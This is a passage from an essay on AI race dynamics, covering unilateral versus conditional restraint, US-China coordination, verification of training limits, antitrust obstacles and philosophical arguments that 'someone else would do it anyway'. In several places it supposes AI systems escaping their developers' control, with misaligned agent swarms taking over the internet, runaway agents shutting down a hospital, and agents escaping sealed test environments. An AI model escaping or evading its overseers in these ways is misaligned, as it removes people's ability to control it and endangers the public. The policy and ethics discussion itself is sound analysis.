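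People who distrust unilateral restraint see this as a clear warning, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty, broke it for nearly twenty years and used American restraint as an opportunity. Others answer that the United States lost very little. It still had nuclear weapons, it no longer risked an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk, and its decision made the treaty easier to negotiate. Keeping an American biological arsenal probably wouldn't have persuaded the Soviet Union to give up its own.

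Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their programme until he visited their sites in 1991. His account supports the warning by Koessler and colleagues about developers who are reckless because they expect others to be. It also suggests that setting a good example may not be enough, because a rival that can't check the example may not believe it.

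I think the case mainly supports giving up particular capabilities that a country or company can do without. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, the United States still had nuclear weapons as a deterrent if he was wrong about the Soviet Union. Similarly, a developer could leave detailed virology data out of its training set whatever its rivals did, and probably lose little of its lead. But a country that stopped all frontier training might have nothing to fall back on if its adversary carried on.

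### When only careful developers keep the limit

A limit that only careful developers obey could raise total risk. Anthropic made this argument when it dropped its promise to pause, saying that stopping alone could make the world "less safe", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Suppose a careful developer's model has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has an independent 8% chance. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 10.8%. A 1% limit would make the careful developer stop, and the rival might then gain customers and staff and move faster. The objection that the limit makes everyone less safe succeeds only if this raises the rival's risk above about 10.8%, an increase of about a third. If the rival's risk rose only to 9%, the limit would have helped.

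Some defenders of a single standard would keep the limit even if the rival's risk is 12%. They can argue that a duty not to endanger people differs from a duty to make the world as safe as possible, and that the rival is responsible for the risk it creates. But keeping the limit would leave the schoolteacher in Kenya, whom it is supposed to protect, worse off. If the risk is wrong because she hasn't consented to it, it should matter that she would probably choose 10.8% over 12%.

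A better reply is that a developer should not decide for itself whether it qualifies for an exception. If it wants to continue, it has a strong incentive to conclude that its absence would make its rivals much more dangerous, and Coxon's remark about paranoia suggests that some developers already exaggerate the threat. A regulator could instead decide whether an exception was justified, publish its reasons and set an end date. This would give up part of the original view, because rivals' conduct could then affect which standard applied.

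The harm from stopping also depends on how long the developer stops and what it keeps doing. It can still sell older models that meet the limit and use the money for safety research. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week training delay, according to WPXI. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company. They might react differently to an absolute limit with no end date, since nobody knows whether the necessary safeguards would take weeks or years.

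## The case for restraint that depends on the rival's restraint

A developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless rival, and one that copies the rival's lapses adds to the danger. A conditional commitment, which is a promise to keep a safeguard if stated facts about rivals hold, could avoid both problems. For example, the United States could promise not to train any model above a certain size as long as inspectors confirm that China isn't training one either. Appendix A of Anthropic's policy contains promises of this kind between companies, but most proposals are about countries.

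In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make such promises workable. Their letter, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They wanted those tools ready but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

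### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks). They believe that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but they argue that anyone who accepts them should expect a race to be extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

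The first risk is war. If an American project were about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. Keeping the research secret would make an attack more tempting, because China could no longer keep pace by stealing it. China might not attack if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

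The second danger is loss of control. Gradual progress would let other countries catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve extremely fast. Such fast progress would also leave developers the least time to check that their methods of control still worked. A model that could defeat any army would threaten its own country if it escaped.

Even a model that stayed under control would concentrate power. The company, official or agency in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, so a race meant to protect democracy could lead to a coup in the United States.

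If these dangers are large enough, each country would prefer that nobody built superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side likes mutual restraint best and races only because it fears the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would race even if it were sure the other wouldn't.

In their numerical example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets nothing. Suppose the United States thinks there is a chance *p* that China will hold back. Holding back is worth 10*p* points on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is more than 1/9, so the United States would need to be only about 11% confident that China will hold back.

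The result is very sensitive to the numbers. If mutual restraint were worth 3 points instead of 10, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident that China would also hold back. If racing alone were worth 12 points, the United States would do better by racing, no matter how much it trusted China.

Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" sounds like the 12-point case. Katzke and Futerman would say that he underestimates the dangers of winning, and they may be right. But a trust dilemma exists only if leaders see the payoffs as Katzke and Futerman do. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* similarly cites a formal race model in which the trailing country stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it runs short of chips.

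The argument is also weaker against people who expect a smaller advantage from leading in AI. Someone may want the United States to stay ahead because a better model helps with hacking and drones, without thinking it would decide a war. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. In practice the two goals are hard to separate, because companies pursue both by training ever more capable general models.

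### Who moves first, and what happens after a refusal

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, wants the United States to act before China does. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the country should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He thinks learning to make superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

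*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and take on heavier duties in stages.

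Amodei makes coordination with China the third of his three steps for pacing AI development, though he says the steps needn't happen strictly in order. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to start with narrow agreements, such as safety tests before release and a ban on AI help with biological weapons. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might come later. He also thinks widening the American lead over the next three to five years would create more room to negotiate.

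| Plan | First move | If China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | The United States pauses alone, then negotiates | The United States resumes as slowly as it can without losing, and tries to slow China down |
| Scher and colleagues | Both countries start with transparency measures | The plan can't begin, because its sanctions are for other countries that stay out |
| Amodei | The United States keeps its chip controls and seeks narrow agreements | Democracies slow down by no more than their lead |

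Lifland's opening pause would require the United States to sacrifice something before China had given anything in return. The sacrifice is partly intentional, since a gesture without one would be poor evidence of good faith. It would also be smaller than it looks if ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers slow down when American ones do. The fallback, going "as slowly as possible without losing", is harder because the United States would need to know how fast China was moving, and after a failed negotiation it would have no inspectors there to find out.

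If Lifland is right that many years are needed, small domestic steps can't replace a deal. His group used a model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both forecasts are uncertain, but the delays are far shorter than the years Lifland thinks are needed.

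A different problem with Amodei's timetable is that he hopes to strengthen America's bargaining position over three to five years, but he warned in September that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He would presumably rely on domestic rules in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* also reports that Beijing objects to measures that could keep it from catching up. A wider American lead might therefore make Beijing less willing to sign an agreement.

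Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both sides. Such a threat works only if China can escape the restrictions by signing, so the chip controls that Amodei would keep alongside a deal give China no reason to sign one.

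A deal between two countries would also need to extend to other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. The coalition they propose would deny chips to countries that stayed out, then impose sanctions, and as a last resort disrupt their AI projects. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* instead proposes a United Nations process in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the standards. That is fairer to people outside the two superpowers, but it would probably be slow.

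### What verification would have to show

Verification means checking that another party keeps its safety commitments. How reliable it must be depends on what a country fears. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China builds one if the United States doesn't. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it should build. If inspections cut the chance of China building one to 5%, it should stop, even though the inspectors could still miss something.

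The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². The ban is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times the limit. Inspectors would have to find out where the chips are, what they are being used for, and whether researchers have learned to do the same work with fewer.

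Finding chips is the most practical of these tasks, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Governments could look for them using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and surprise inspections. The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025.

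Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The New Indian Express notes that satellites can count the missiles capped by the SALT agreements of the 1970s, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. The difficulty of verification is a serious objection to a speed limit on self-improvement. Katzke and Futerman also seem too optimistic when they say that a superintelligence project would stand out by the size of its data centres, since companies also need very large ones to serve customers. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

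Research may be the hardest thing to check, because people can develop new ideas without using electricity that an inspector could detect. Scher and colleagues say that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, which is below the ban's threshold. They would therefore restrict some AI research, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad policy. They would enforce the restrictions by interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers, and they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

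Inspectors would also need to detect cheating quickly. If they have a 50% chance each month of discovering a secret training run, the chance that it is still hidden after four months is about 6%. That is reassuring if a cheater needs a year to gain a dangerous advantage, but not if it needs six weeks. Scher and colleagues concede that a country could break out of the agreement they propose fairly fast, because it would still have its chips.

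Inspections can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose a country's military secrets. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre might learn how to attack it. Keeping the largest training sites away from military systems would reduce this problem, though companies would still worry about their trade secrets.

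### What exists so far

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making a slowdown verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. They would have desks, access badges and company laptops, so they could check whether a company that had promised to delay a training run was quietly continuing it. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some. Embedded evaluators could help American companies trust one another, but they do much less for trust between countries, because evaluators in San Francisco can't see what is happening in Hangzhou, and Beijing has little reason to take an American nonprofit's word about American companies.

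Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the security firm Gladstone AI, said in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence doesn't exist yet. He thinks a treaty is unrealistic because the Senate would have to ratify it, and he expects the two presidents to negotiate only after an AI disaster has killed many people. They would then have to rely on whatever verification tools already existed, which is a good reason to build them now. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

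That dialogue became official in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel and to hold the next exchange on AI risks by November, *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that they signed no formal AI agreement.

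At the time, neither government had said what counts as an incident or which agency would answer the call, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo said each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other.

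The hotline could still prevent a war. If runaway agents from an American company shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* lists actions that the other side could mistake for an attack as one thing the hotline might cover. But neither government could use the hotline to verify what the other is doing, because each decides what to report, and a secret training run that goes smoothly would produce no incident to report.

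### Competition law

Agreements between companies to slow down are legally riskier than a pause by one company alone. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to release no new models for three months, their customers would have to keep paying for the old ones, which is also what a cartel would want. Competition law is therefore a particular obstacle to conditional restraint.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says that limiting output, dividing markets and sharing sensitive information could violate American law. He adds that fear of an investigation can deter companies even from legal plans. In 2024, Anthropic asked the government for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation it would permit.

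A safety motive may not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that barred engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was harmful. A court could reject an agreed pause for the same reason. Joint safety tests and accident reports probably carry less legal risk, since they needn't restrict what anyone sells.

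Felstead suggests new legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing, along with clearer guidance from regulators. Amodei wants a waiver that would let companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress. A waiver should be narrow, because the leading companies could otherwise use safety as an excuse to shut out smaller ones. Companies can already lobby together for a law that binds the whole industry, which avoids most of the legal risk. An American waiver also couldn't cover Chinese companies. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* notes that Anthropic thinks a meaningful slowdown would need laboratories in several countries to agree.

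### Asking less of a rival

Two well-known treaties gave some countries lighter duties to make an agreement possible. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten more years to comply. China and India still stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help pay for the change. Rich countries had almost entirely stopped producing CFCs by 1996, and developing countries had by 2010. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined the treaty.

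The delay allowed CFC production to grow in some developing countries during the 1990s, and smugglers sold the chemicals where they were already illegal. Rich countries also paid billions of dollars into the fund. Around 2018, after the ban covered every country, scientists noticed an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC and traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. Scientists could detect that violation from air samples taken in another country, an advantage an AI treaty wouldn't have.

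The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, created a lasting inequality. It recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the five to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, though alliances and American pressure also helped.

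More than fifty years later, the five still have their weapons, and many other members think they have broken their side of the bargain. India has always refused to join the treaty, which it considers discriminatory. Pakistan and Israel never joined either, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

An AI agreement like the Montreal Protocol could set one ceiling for everyone and let the country that is behind reach it later. The United States would stop at its present level of capability. China, if it is seven months behind, could keep training for about seven months and then stop at the same level. This would answer Goldstein and Salib's point about permanent second place. But the United States would lose its lead and would have to trust China to stop at the ceiling, so inspections should start well before China reached it.

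A bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty would let the United States and China keep the most capable models while everyone else gave up building them in exchange for access. The draft by Scher and colleagues is partly like this, because those two countries would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement. But they would also have to give up large training runs, so they would have more say in decisions but not better models.

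Equal rules can also produce unequal burdens. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war unless American progress slows. The two countries agree to monitoring that applies mostly to the United States, because China has so little computing power to check. China might also get older American models or a share of the economic gains. A rule that inspectors visit every site with more than a thousand chips would similarly put most of the inspections in the United States, without mentioning either country.

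A grace period is much riskier for AI than it was for CFCs. A country that used small amounts of CFCs for ten more years did little extra damage, but a single model that escapes control could do all its damage at once. A reluctant country could reasonably have two years without inspectors if its models stayed far below the frontier, but not if it were training frontier models, where inspections matter most. Lighter reporting duties or help with the cost of compliance would be safer to offer.

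### Giving safety methods to an adversary

An adversary may have weak safeguards because it doesn't know how to build better ones. Teaching it how would make its models less dangerous without requiring it to slow down. The teacher would benefit too, because an escaped Chinese model, for example, could also harm Americans.

The United States did something like this with nuclear weapons. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons stationed in Europe, so nobody could arm one without a code. That December, John McNaughton, a senior Defense Department lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, apparently hoping the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. The government seems to have shared the idea but not the designs. The Soviet Union developed its own locks, but it is hard to know how much the speech contributed.

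Sharing equipment has been harder. After 2001 the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons but did not share the locks it uses on its own, partly for legal reasons. Some Pakistani officials also suspected that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable the weapons. China might suspect American monitoring software in the same way. A published method avoids this problem because Chinese engineers can study it and build their own version.

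Some AI safety methods make a model more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Training that gets a model to follow instructions reliably would also improve a model built for surveillance or hacking. Designs for sealed test environments and reports of how agents have escaped from them carry less of this risk, so they are better to share first. Sharing them could still backfire if it made a government confident enough to build something it would otherwise have been afraid to try.

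Trump has said the United States won't share its AI advances with China, VietNamNet reports. He could keep that policy and still let American companies tell their Chinese counterparts how a swarm of agents escaped. Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing, by The New Indian Express's count, although the data would be much easier to offer.

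## Whether it matters that someone else would do it anyway

A developer that can't persuade its rivals to hold back may see no point in holding back alone. This is the no-difference argument, the claim that an act is permissible because the same harm would happen without it. Moral philosophers have argued about it for more than fifty years, mostly with examples about weapons, voting and pollution.

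### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), describes a young chemist called George who can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the research will continue without him, and that the job will otherwise go to a chemist with no scruples who would probably push it along faster.

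The Anthropic staff whom Jacob Coxon described, who felt they had to get there first, reason in much the same way.

A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, would apparently tell George to take the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons research would go more slowly. Bernard Williams thinks this answer is wrong. He traces it to the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do, which he calls negative responsibility. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons, and he would have to work on them merely because someone else is eager to. Williams calls this demand an attack on George's integrity, because it separates his actions from the convictions he lives by.

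Bernard Williams doesn't think one should always refuse, though. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot and offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting foreigner, shoots one himself. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it, but denies that this is obvious.

Consequentialists reply that one person's refusal to do wrong may harm others. Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), imagines Jim refusing to shoot one person to save nineteen others because he has read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must keep his integrity. We might admire a man who couldn't bring himself to shoot, but Glover points out that this doesn't make his decision right. He also distrusts the feelings involved, comparing them to the guilt that an atheist who went to church as a child may still feel about lying in bed on a Sunday morning.

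Glover's reply is strong when nineteen lives depend on the choice, but weaker for George, who can only hope to do less damage than the other chemist would. In AI, the integrity argument seems to apply more to employees than to companies. An engineer who believes frontier training is wrong has George's reason to leave, even if someone less scrupulous takes her job. A company has no life to build around a conviction, so its case for refusing must depend mainly on the harm it would do and what it owes other people.

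### Thresholds and beans

If the no-difference argument worked, it would excuse a great deal. Glover notes that people used it to defend British arms sales to South Africa under apartheid, and that it would also excuse working as a hired killer, since somebody will always take the job. But he found that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences would have a hard time refuting it.

Glover separates two situations that people often confuse. An election has what he calls an absolute threshold: a candidate with 1,001 votes beats one with 1,000, and further votes for the winner don't change the result. In a power shortage, one person's heater might leave a whole community without electricity for a hundredth of a second longer. Nobody would notice, but the harm is real and grows with every extra heater.

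Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village to show why unnoticeable harms count. A hundred villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody. But every bandit still eats a hundred beans and every villager still goes hungry. Glover concludes that if a hundred acts together do a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it.

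Loss-of-control risks mostly add up, so a developer can't treat its contribution as zero just because it is small beside everyone else's. This reasoning doesn't show that one more unguarded model does any harm through misuse once several equally useful ones exist, because people who want to misuse a model can already use those.

*Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes from a Pomona College ethics class, records a student's objection to Glover. The student argues that each driver in Los Angeles causes so little of the pollution that driving may not be wrong, even if the driver's share is above zero. That is plausible for one driver, but a single company could do far more harm. A model that gave each of eight billion people an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying would cause 80,000 deaths on average.

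Glover is also unsure that a very small harm matters when nobody else adds to it. He is inclined to say that a person who ignores an appeal to save electricity does no harm if everyone else in the country complies. On this view, other people's carelessness can make an act worse, because it turns a negligible effect into part of a serious one. Developers who point to their rivals' carelessness usually conclude that it makes their own conduct less bad.

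Glover doesn't think the no-difference argument can be answered with the familiar question "What if everyone did that?" A weapons scientist can reply that he would be happy for everyone to take such a job if someone equally able would otherwise take it. If we don't let him consider what others will do, relying on that question can lead to disaster. A country facing a nuclear-armed enemy might disarm because it would be good if everyone did, and then be destroyed. Likewise, asking what would happen if every developer raced doesn't settle what a developer should do when the others are already racing.

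### What people do together

Derek Parfit offers a better answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) for cases where one more unguarded model changes nothing. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If we look only at the effects of single acts, we must conclude that neither did anything wrong, which Parfit calls absurd. He argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

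This view needs a rule for who belongs to the group, or everyone on Earth would share the blame. Parfit picks out the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm if all of them had acted differently. The victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire isn't in the group because the gunmen could have prevented the death without him. If an attacker could have used any of five unguarded models equally well, all five developers belong to the group, since he would still have succeeded if only four had added filters. A sixth developer that kept its filter doesn't belong to it.

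Parfit later changed his mind. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he says the two gunmen acted wrongly together, although neither acted wrongly as an individual if we consider only the difference his own act made. Each may still deserve blame, depending on what he had reason to believe. A gunman who didn't know about the other had every reason to think he was cutting the victim's life short. If the two agreed to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would. In the hardest case, they never agreed but each was certain the other would shoot, and Parfit thinks any blame then depends on why they did it.

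Developers can rarely be that certain. Parfit says that if restraint has no downside and there is the slightest chance that enough others will join in, a consequentialist ought to hold back. If restraint does have a downside, the size of the chance matters too. In the earlier example of five models, only a full set of filters lowered the misuse risk, from 2% to 0.2%. If one developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the other four have filters, keeping its own lowers the expected risk by 0.18 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, that saves 1,800 lives on average, which is enough to justify losing many sales.

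A 10% chance may be too optimistic, but even a far smaller one could matter. As Parfit points out, nobody would want a nuclear engineer to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

### Whether a single contribution matters

Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), thinks consequentialists can condemn such acts without blaming people for what a group does. He argues that single acts do make a difference in these cases, even when they seem not to. One example is buying a chicken from a supermarket, which seems not to affect how many chickens the shop orders.

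*Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) explains his answer for cases with a hidden threshold. Suppose a shop orders another crate of 25 chickens each time it sells 25. Each purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so on average it leads to one more chicken. A developer's decision could work the same way. One more company dropping a safeguard will probably change nothing, but it might convince the rest that the safeguard will not last.

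The chance and the size of the effect don't always cancel out. If the shop throws away unsold chickens and rarely changes its orders, a customer's chance of triggering a change may be far below 1 in 25. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response* argues against Kagan, Parfit and others who rely on expected effects in this way. A developer would need some evidence about how its rivals respond before it could quantify its influence.

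Kagan also rejects the idea that each member of a group is responsible for an equal share of the harm, because belonging to the group doesn't show that one's own act caused any of it. He then asks how a group's duty should guide one member, which is a problem for Parfit's earlier view. One of five developers could know that they are together doing wrong and still not know what to do if the other four won't cooperate.

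Julia Nefsky, in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), takes a position between these two. She uses Parfit's example of ten thousand people who each have a pint of water to give to ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. A cart will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man no more than a drop. Nefsky thinks giving a pint can help to relieve the men's thirst even if it doesn't change the outcome by itself. But if a pint really were useless, she doesn't think taking part in the effort would be a good reason to give it, since someone who only wanted to show concern could hold up a banner instead.

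Nefsky's objection is a useful test for safeguards. A filter that could never stop an attacker or help bring about a wider standard would do little to prevent harm. But a filter that turns away even a few amateurs, or makes it easier for regulators to require filters from every developer, helps prevent a catastrophe even if no single refusal prevents one.

### Whether the same harm would really happen

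The claim that "someone else will do it" doesn't specify who will or when. Suppose a developer releases an unguarded model in January, and a rival would have released an equivalent one in July. If attackers would use such a model twice a year on average, the earlier release leads to one extra attack. Defenders also lose six months of preparation time.

The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is weakest for the company in the lead, because its rivals don't yet have an equivalent model and it can only predict that they will. Parfit says that unreasonable beliefs can't justify an act, so a sincere but careless prediction isn't enough. The prediction is particularly suspect if the rivals plan to go ahead only because they expect the leader to.

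George's colleague knew who would get the job if George refused it. There was only one job, so George could keep the more zealous chemist out by taking it. A careful AI developer usually joins a race without removing anyone from it. With the earlier figures of 3% for a careful developer and 8% for a careless one, replacing the careless one would cut the risk by 5 percentage points, but competing alongside it would add nearly 3. The argument for George taking the job applies to AI only to the extent that the careful company takes away chips, researchers or customers that the careless one needs.

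George would also do less damage than his rival because he is less eager. Glover considers a weapons scientist who works as slowly as he can without getting sacked. A frontier developer can't easily copy him, because it keeps its place only by improving its models about as fast as its competitors. It has to be safer in some way other than working slowly, such as by having better test environments.

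The argument that someone else would do it anyway also applies to the good a developer does. Parfit imagines a hundred trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform. If someone else will take my place there, I should go and save ten other people instead. Similarly, if a company leaves out the harm that a rival's model would do anyway, it should also leave out the medical discoveries that the rival's model would have made. The remaining benefit may be quite small, which leaves less to justify even a small added risk.

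### How joining the race changes it

The no-difference argument treats other people's behaviour as fixed. Bernard Williams accepts that people tend to think they may do what someone else has already done, but he discounts this effect in George's case because George has no public role and his fellow chemists have probably made up their minds. A leading AI company does have a public role, since competitors study its safety framework and recruit its staff, and governments ask it what is feasible.

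Glover thinks such side effects are often the best reply to a weapons scientist who argues that someone else would do the work anyway. The scientist can make the work slightly less respectable by refusing on principle, but will look like a hypocrite if he accepts and then campaigns against it. Glover concedes that an obscure scientist with a large family to feed might still have good reason to accept, whereas someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could influence many people by refusing.

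Glover also describes effects that feed on themselves, which he calls spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too, and nobody can say in advance which sale will start the collapse. A race to the bottom is also a spiral, so a developer that keeps a safeguard might help to prevent one.

Anthropic didn't prevent a race by holding back its first chatbot in 2022, but it was a small company then. Now that it is one of the leading companies, its choices are much more likely to affect how its rivals behave. That makes setting a good example more valuable, but it also makes it harder for Anthropic to claim that the race would be just as fast without it.

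### Doing harm and failing to prevent it

A careful developer that stays in the race accepts some risk of causing a catastrophe itself in order to make one by a rival less likely. A consequentialist would simply compare the two risks. Most people think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one, so they would want the risk from the rival to fall by considerably more than the risk from the careful developer rises.

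Glover doubts that this distinction has much weight. He doesn't see why shooting a captive is worse than refusing when you know that a soldier will shoot the same man. Bernard Williams agrees that the line between acting and not acting is too unclear to settle hard cases, and relies instead on the difference between one's own projects and someone else's. If Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, because he could still let the captives go. In the same way, a careless developer can't blame its unsafe model on a careful developer that withdrew. A developer that relaxes its safeguards also can't truthfully say that its rivals left it no choice, no matter how much it stood to lose by keeping them.

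Jim also has excuses that a developer lacks. The man he shoots would have died anyway, nineteen others certainly live, and the captives are begging him to accept. If a frontier model escapes its developer's control, it may kill people whom no rival's model would have harmed. The people at risk haven't asked the developer to build it, and nobody can be certain it will save anyone.

Dropping a pathogen filter is more like Jim's case in one respect, since an attacker with a choice of models might kill the same people whichever he used. Unlike Jim's choice, though, it saves nobody, and its benefits are mostly convenience for honest biologists and more revenue for the company. The attacker also bears most of the responsibility because he himself decides to kill. When a model escapes during training, there may be no other person whose decision comes between the developer's actions and the harm.

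### What the argument can establish

At best, the no-difference argument shows that refraining does less good than it seems. That can be a good reason to drop an expensive filter that attackers can easily avoid, if the developer has checked the facts.

The fact that someone else would supply the model doesn't show that supplying it is innocent. If two gunmen shoot a person and either shot would have been enough to kill, one man's shot doesn't make the other's harmless. An employee may also have promised not to do such work, or may share the reasons for refusing of George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example who is offered a job in weapons research.

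Even if this argument justifies relaxing one safeguard, it doesn't automatically justify relaxing another. A rival's unguarded answers about pathogens are no reason for a developer to weaken its test environments or its protection against theft. And if the rival adds a good filter next month, the developer loses its justification and should restore its own filter, which it can't do for a model whose weights it has already published.

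Bernard Williams worries that people who get used to asking what an extreme situation would justify may come to see less extreme situations as different only in degree, and reason about them in the same way. In 2023, Anthropic's exception for careless rivals applied only in an "extreme emergency", but a year later the test was much broader. This is the sort of drift Williams had in mind, though the company may have had other reasons for the change.

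Suppose two developers remove equivalent filters on the same day, and an attacker then uses one of their models to make a weapon. Each developer can correctly say that if it had kept its filter, the attacker would have used the other's model. But they could have prevented the attack if both had kept their filters. Parfit argues that someone who did the best he could, given what others did, may still have acted wrongly. He should also have asked whether he belonged to a group that could do better, and whether he could have persuaded it to. Before using the other's carelessness as a justification, each developer should at least have proposed that both keep their filters, or supported a law requiring them to.

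## Whether a rival's violations release one from duty

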